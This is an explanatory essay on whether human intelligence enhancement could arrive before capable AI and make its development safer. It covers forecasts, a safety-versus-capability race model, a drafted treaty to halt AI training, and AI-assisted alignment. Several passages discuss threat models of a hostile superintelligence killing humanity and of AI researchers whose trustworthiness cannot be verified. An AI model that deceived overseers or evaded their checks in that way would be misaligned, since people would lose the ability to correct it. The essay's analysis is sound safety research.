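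Forecasts for whole brain emulation are older and less certain. Anders Sandberg's 2014 simulation of possible research paths put the median arrival date near 2060, if emulation arrives at all. Traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point gave emulation a 48% chance of arriving by 2039, but markets on distant events are weak evidence because traders prefer bets that settle soon. Even with all the microscopes Zanichelli and colleagues think a human brain would need, a scan started in 2030 would not finish until 2040.

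| Forecast | Expected date | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated AI research | 2027 | Not yet born |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | 19 |
| Experts, AGI | 2050 | 22 |
| Sandberg, emulation | About 2060 | About 32 |

Enhancement through embryos could therefore precede emulation. It could precede software AI only if AI arrives as late as the institute forecasts, or later, and even the institute's median date falls before the child would finish a doctorate. The experts' forecasts imply a roughly 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050, so someone who trusts them can reasonably treat embryo selection as a bet on a slow transition. But anyone who finds the AI Futures Project's forecasts even partly convincing can't rely on embryo selection.

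### What could change the order

A long enforced halt to AI development would do the most to help embryo methods. If capable AI is about four years of work away, a halt that began in 2027 would have to last 20 years just for AI and the selected child to arrive together. If enhanced people needed a decade to do research first, the halt would have to last perhaps 30 years. It would also have to cover research on chips and algorithms, or developers could make up much of the lost time afterward. Several leading companies backed a voluntary slowdown in 2026, but President Trump and the head of Nvidia opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

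AI progress could also plateau without anyone imposing a limit. Part of the recent pace may come from companies shifting their computing budgets towards training on checkable tasks. They can make that shift only once, so growth may slow when such training already uses a large share of the budget. Progress could also stall at tasks that require judgment if nobody finds a good way to train for it. For enhanced people to arrive first, though, a plateau would have to last until the 2050s, not just a few years, and the industry has the money and motive to look for a way around it.

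Methods that enhance adults could work within a much shorter delay, and the first recipients could be people who already work on AI. A 30-point gain would raise the average IQ of a group of 1,000 researchers from 130 to 160, while using embryo selection for every US IVF birth would add only about 430 people with IQs above 145 each year. But the 30-point figure is Benson-Tilsen's untested estimate of the most that adult gene editing could achieve.

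The history of CRISPR is a rough guide to how long such a treatment might take. Researchers showed in 2012 how to aim it at a chosen stretch of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. If somebody demonstrated a working method for the brain in 2027, the same 11 years would lead to approval in 2038. AI would reach a year-long horizon after that if doublings take 12 months, but well before it if they take 4 or 7. Brain editing would probably take longer than 11 years, because doctors can't take brain cells out, edit and check them, and put them back, as they do with blood stem cells. Recipients would also need time to turn greater ability into research.

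AI itself could speed up the biology, for example by finding the variants that affect intelligence or working out how to give lab-grown eggs the right epigenetic marks, but it can't make a child grow up sooner. If iterated selection needs ten more years of research and its first children then need 24 years to become researchers, AI that did the research ten times faster would cut the total from 34 years to 25. Methods for enhancing adults would speed up more, because research makes up a larger share of the wait, though trials would still take years to reveal slow side effects. An AI able to solve these problems with little human help might also be able to design its own successor, in which case capable machines would have arrived before the enhanced people.

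## Whether smarter people would build machine intelligence more safely

If enhanced people arrived in time, they would probably build machine intelligence sooner than anyone else could. Supporters of enhancement think enhanced people would also build it more safely, enough to justify the lost time. Nobody has measured either effect, so the dispute is about what kind of work safety requires and what enhanced people would choose to do.

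### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom's argument in The Conversation has four premises:

1. Unless some catastrophe comes first, people will eventually build machines that surpass them.
2. Smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so enhancement would bring that day forward.
3. Smarter people would also understand better what they were building, and oversee it more competently.
4. The gain in competence outweighs the loss of time.

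Few people dispute the second premise. On the third, Bostrom set a high standard for competence, hoping developers could prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise.

### A race between safety and capability

A simple model shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose that building a superintelligence will take *C* more years at the ordinary pace, and learning to control one will take *S* years. Enhancement multiplies the pace of capability work by *c* and the pace of safety work by *s*. Safety work finishes first if

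*S*/*s* < *C*/*c*, or equivalently *s*/*c* > *S*/*C*.

If *C* is 45 years and *S* is 60, safety work has to speed up at least 1.33 times as much as capability work. If both speed up equally, capability work still finishes first, and the disaster comes sooner.

The requirement gets stricter if enhanced people arrive late. If everyone works at the ordinary pace for the first *T* years, the condition becomes

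*s*/*c* > (*S* − *T*) / (*C* − *T*).

If enhanced researchers are available after 24 years, the required ratio is 1.7, and a further ten-year delay raises it to 2.4. This fits an argument in the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) that bringing enhancement forward by ten years is worthwhile even if it remains decades away. The benefit disappears if AI arrives first, which is more likely on current trends.

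By Amdahl's law, the speed-up for each kind of work depends on the share that needs intelligence rather than computing power, money or patience. Suppose that enhanced researchers do the part that needs intelligence three times as fast and everything else at the ordinary pace. The shares here are invented:

| Work | Share that needs intelligence | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 50% | 1.5 |
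| Capability research that needs new ideas | 80% | 2.1 |
| Capability research that mostly needs computing power | 30% | 1.25 |

For the first kind of capability research, *s*/*c* is 0.7, so enhancement makes matters worse. For the second kind, *s*/*c* is 1.2, so enhancement helps, though not enough in the example above.

The model leaves out mistakes. If a project involves ten decisions and a single wrong one ruins it, a team that gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time, while a team that is right 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time. Enhanced people could therefore make the transition safer without doing safety research any faster, provided they made fewer serious mistakes.

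### Halt first, then augment

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI development first, then enhance researchers and give them years or decades to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of their book's online supplement, they compare enhanced people competing with AI to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, racing the Model T.

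In the model, *c* is zero for as long as a halt lasts. The benefit of enhancement during a halt depends on how hard the safety problem is. Suppose that enhanced researchers arrive after 24 years and work four times as fast as ordinary ones. If alignment needs 30 years of ordinary work, enhancement shortens that to 25.5 years, a saving of 4.5 years. If it needs 100 years, enhancement shortens that to 43, a saving of 57.

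Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is even harder, and that it might be solvable only with enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also from the supplement, they compare today's researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to make gold should feel different from merely believing you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Scientists normally learn they were wrong when an experiment fails, but with superintelligence, the first serious failure might kill everyone.

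They cite Einstein as someone who needed less correction, because he worked out general relativity from sparse evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. They hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make many mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident.

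Einstein is an awkward example, since he also spent his last three decades on a unified field theory that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence that overconfidence falls as intelligence rises beyond the present human range. Some critics suggest it would be easier to organise research so that nobody acts on a solution until they are extremely sure of it. That would help if reviewers could recognise a false solution, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could.

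### What a halt would involve

Yudkowsky and Soares' colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total and monitor runs above 10²². The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

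These limits are reasonably consistent with each other. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to police than chips.

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last for decades. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They admit that a global agreement would mean giving up useful AI, could expose sensitive information and might help authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

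Waiting would also mean more deaths if a safe superintelligence could cure diseases. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that a hostile superintelligence would kill the same patients, and that medical research could continue without superintelligence. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

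Whether that answer works depends on how large the risk is. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.8 billion people, or 22% of today's population, would die during a 30-year halt. Suppose that only people now alive count, that a safe superintelligence would immediately end death, and that brain preservation doesn't work. If rushing carries a 50% risk of extinction, the halt saves more of them only if it brings the risk below 36%. If rushing carries a 10% risk, the halt saves fewer even if it removes the risk. These assumptions are as unfavourable to waiting as possible. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

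### Would they only build AI sooner?

Benson-Tilsen, who wants many people to have intelligence at +7 SD, has written the most detailed arguments on both sides. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) explains why he expects human intelligence amplification (HIA) to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists every reason he could think of why it might increase that risk, including some he does not believe. Both posts assume that AI with general human-level abilities would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first.

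His shortest argument is a version of the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check on bias towards the status quo. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. One reply in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in ability could leave regulators behind. The claim that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk is also open to doubt, because people who weren't intelligent enough to build a superintelligence would be in no danger from one.

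A stronger argument is that extra brainpower should help safety more than capability. It takes more knowledge to heal a patient with a knife than to injure one, and Benson-Tilsen thinks AI is similar, because far more designs would be dangerous than beneficial. Capability researchers can also learn by trial and error, since their failures so far have been survivable. Safety researchers may get only one attempt at the critical system, so they have to rely more on theory and foresight.

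His second post gives reasons to expect the opposite. Capability researchers can test ideas on existing systems, and a new training method often works with many designs. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems they worry about, and their insights often show that an approach won't work. A newcomer to alignment has to learn most of the known obstacles before making a useful proposal, so the work is hard to divide among many people.

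Benson-Tilsen concludes that capability research gains from a larger supply of fairly able people, while alignment gains most from a few extraordinary ones. The normal curve gives this some support. If a whole generation came from best-of-ten selection using the Nucleus score, people with IQs above 130 would be about 2.5 times as common, and people above 160 about 4 times. If capability work needed the first group and safety work the second, and progress in each were proportional to the group's size, *s*/*c* would be 1.6. Stronger enhancement would raise the ratio further.

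But this advantage applies only to some capability research. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which runs proven ideas at enormous scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new theoretical ideas. Like alignment, Blue research needs extraordinary people, so enhancement could speed it up just as much. It is also harder to regulate, because someone can do it on an ordinary computer. This is a serious difficulty for halting AI first, because the halt would have to hold while more people became able to make a breakthrough in private.

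### What enhanced people would choose to work on

The model's *s* and *c* also depend on career choices. AI companies offer money and status, and their technical problems attract able people. Benson-Tilsen notes that people keep joining the industry despite years of warnings, so enhanced children might join too.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most. The commenter's evidence was that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on reducing the risks of AI. Ten years ago, one could have supposed that they had never thought about these risks, but the commenter considered that explanation no longer plausible. Other estimates in the thread range from 1 million to 7.5 million people, which doesn't change the argument. The evidence is weaker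 if many of those people have considered the risk and think it is small or beyond their power to change.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter AI researchers would grasp the danger more vividly, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He concedes that very intelligent people can also talk themselves into believing what suits them, but thinks this is harder when the danger feels concrete. He also hopes that if a large group of obviously more able people agreed that building superintelligence was too dangerous, ordinary researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. But if the enhanced people thought the risk was small, their prestige would weaken the case for caution.

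He also expects enhancement to reduce the demand for AI, because a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to risk building it. Sceptics doubt that a shortage of geniuses motivates developers. Companies build AI because they think they can, and because they expect machines to be cheaper and easier to control than employees. Even very able employees need sleep and salaries, so the commercial motive would remain.

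### Intelligence without wisdom

Raising IQ alone might make people better at developing dangerous technology without making them better at deciding whether to use it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without the self-control that would probably keep the child from doing much damage. In Gizmodo's *Is human super intelligence a bad idea*, the philosopher Mark Walker has a similar worry about people who become brilliant at physics and mathematics but lack the right virtues. He thinks enhancement might work if it also increased modesty and self-reflection.

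The objection applies to alignment research itself. Benson-Tilsen says this research takes more patience, humility and willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas than capability research does, and he expects these traits to be less closely tied to IQ. If so, enhancement would speed up a smaller share of safety work.

His main reply is that wisdom and judgment are also difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them, as it should with working out how to spread better values or persuade the world to stop AI for a century. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that wisdom would rise as quickly as technical skill. Embryo selection can't aim at wisdom directly, because nobody has a good test of it from which to build a score. One commenter thought wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence. If so, enhanced children's upbringing and schooling could matter as much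 as their genes.

### Power, access and consent

Enhanced people might also use their abilities to take control, a fear that Yudkowsky and Soares accept as reasonable in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They think the danger is manageable if the first people enhanced are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. People have long experience of restraining ambitious colleagues, which they lack with superintelligence.

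Those safeguards require somebody to choose who gets enhanced. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access instead, because he considers restricted access largely infeasible and ethically problematic. Wide access would also help the majority keep a dangerous minority in check. But it gives up control over what enhanced people do, so many of them could join AI companies. A small selected team would avoid that problem but would concentrate power. Its members might also share blind spots, and the public might trust them too much.

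Even open access would be unequal at first. Benson-Tilsen expects strong genetic methods to be very expensive for a decade or two and then much cheaper, as happened with computers and phones. He thinks people who aren't rich would gain more in total in the long run. But for making AI safe, the early years matter most. The first enhanced adults would largely be the children of people who could pay the early price, and the transition to machine intelligence might be over before anyone else's children grew up.

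Children can't consent to being enhanced. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents who use a controversial technology might be unusually inclined to enlist their children in a cause, and that a government could do so by force. The cause could be AI development or the plan to prevent a disaster. A child whose parents selected embryos to produce an alignment researcher might feel less free to become a musician. Parents already make large choices for their children, and higher intelligence is useful in many careers, so selecting for it need not commit a child to anything. But people who plan to respect the children's own career choices have to accept that most of them will work on something other than alignment. Enhancing adult volunteers would avoid the problem, but no method exists.

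### Enhanced people or AI assistants

AI may be able to supply extra competence sooner than human enhancement could. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for directing the work of advanced AI models towards safety rather than further capability. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, a summary of an earlier essay in the same series, describes this as using AI to improve safety techniques, estimate risk more accurately and increase restraint in development.

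In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith also considers what to do if people can't build an AI that is both better than they are at alignment research and safe to trust. One option is never to build superintelligence. Another is the "enhanced human labor" path, which includes whole brain emulation. This path is attractive because an enhanced person, or a faithful copy of one, might have human-like values by default, whereas building a trustworthy AI researcher requires some success at giving an AI such values.

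Carlsmith sees enhancement as an alternative in case automation fails, not as a reason to abandon automation. He asks those who prefer enhancement to explain why enhanced people would do better if even a trustworthy AI that surpassed human researchers couldn't solve alignment. One possible answer is that people could work on the problem for decades under a halt. Another is that nobody could verify that the AI was trustworthy.

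Yudkowsky and Soares give the second answer. An AI that could solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no set of correct alignment solutions to train it on, and no reliable way to check its proposals.

This difficulty affects both rates. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can judge capability by objective results, such as revenue, but must rely on fallible people to judge alignment. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to make it safe. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that people are already poor at catching errors in what models write, and that early successes could make them complacent.

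In November 2026, METR reported that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, which fits this concern. For now, AI assistants probably speed up capability research more than safety research, which makes *s*/*c* less than one. Enhanced people may have a better ratio, but they don't exist yet. A less ambitious use of AI may carry less risk. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* proposes tools that would help people and institutions solve problems better but leave the judgments to people.

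### Comparing the safety of the routes

The routes differ in whether the resulting intelligence would start with human values, how easily people could inspect and correct it, and how fast it could change or multiply.

| Route | Human values | Inspection and correction | Speed of change | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological enhancement | Inherited, but untested far beyond today's range | Conversation, psychology and law, but no simple way to reverse the change | A generation per round for embryos | Not possible |
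| Brain implants | The owner's own, unless stimulation alters them | Surgeons can remove the device, though its effects on the mind may last | Years per device | The device, not the person |
| Whole brain emulation | Those of the person scanned | Psychology, plus the ability to pause and restore the software | Fast once it runs | One to two and a half days over a 100-gigabit-per-second link |
| Brain-inspired AI | Only those the designers manage to reproduce | Hard, because the design is messy | Fast | Easy |
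| Software AI designed from first principles | None unless the designers specify them | Best in theory | Fast | Easy |
| Current language models | Learned from human text and training, with uncertain results | Hard, because nobody can read most of what the weights do | Weeks to months | Minutes for a large model |

Eth (2017) reports in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that Bostrom ranked brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI as the least safe of the machine routes. Such an AI would be messier than one designed from first principles, so it would be harder to give it the values its developers wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other safeguards that a faithful copy of a person would have. Eth accepts the ranking and draws it as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it becomes a full copy.

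*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017) disputes the ranking. It argues that people can use their knowledge of human minds to predict how a brain-like system will behave, which they can't do with other kinds of AI. Social drives may also be necessary for developing intelligence, so a working system that copies the brain's main principles might be sociable by default. One of the paper's co-authors has since lost confidence in this. Social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so designers might leave them out, and people often behave badly outside the societies that normally restrain them. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, which announces a recent revision to a series on brain-like systems, still describes the problem as open.

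Current language models complicate the ranking because they are software AI that nobody designed from first principles. Training sets their weights automatically, and Scher and colleagues describe the result as effectively opaque. The models therefore have much of the messiness that made Bostrom wary of brain-inspired AI. Enhancement now compares more favourably than it did in 2014, because the leading route to machine intelligence lacks the clarity he hoped for.

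Bostrom seemed to prefer building software AI before emulations, because a world with emulations would still go through a second dangerous transition when somebody built the more powerful software AI. Eth disagrees because he thinks the first transition would make the second safer. Psychologists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and small errors in copying might do little harm because brains tolerate them. A single emulation would be no more likely to take over the world than any of the billions of people who already have human-level intelligence. Emulations of able and ethical people could then work on alignment at high speed.

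Let *r*E be the risk from introducing emulations, *r*M the risk when ordinary people build software AI, and *r*M′ the risk when emulations build it. Emulation first is the safer order if

(1 − *r*E)(1 − *r*M′) > 1 − *r*M.

If *r*M is 50% and *r*E is 10%, emulations have to bring the second risk below 44%, which seems a modest demand. But aiming for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. If emulations cut the second risk to 30% but brain-inspired AI carried a 70% risk, aiming for emulation would be worthwhile only when the chance of getting brain-inspired AI instead was below 39%. Implants pose a smaller version of the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that half-understood discoveries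 about how the brain stores thoughts could inspire AI researchers.

Eth expects people to upload those they consider more ethical than themselves at first, but he concedes that this might not last. In the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which Eth uses as a guide, employers copy whichever emulations are most profitable. Hanson expects most emulations to be patient, law-abiding and careful, but also to live in a much more competitive economy, where firms might neglect safety to win a race.

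Biological enhancement avoids that kind of selection because nobody can copy a person. It also changes people slowly enough for others to notice problems in one generation before enhancing the next. But the claim that enhanced people keep human values is strongest for small changes. Some critics argue that anyone who distrusts complex minds they can't analyse should also be uneasy about a person with an IQ of 300 and ordinary human drives for status. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that researchers would need to be only modestly smarter than the smartest people who have lived. Benson-Tilsen's goal of +7 SD is already beyond the range in which anyone has observed how intelligence relates to character.
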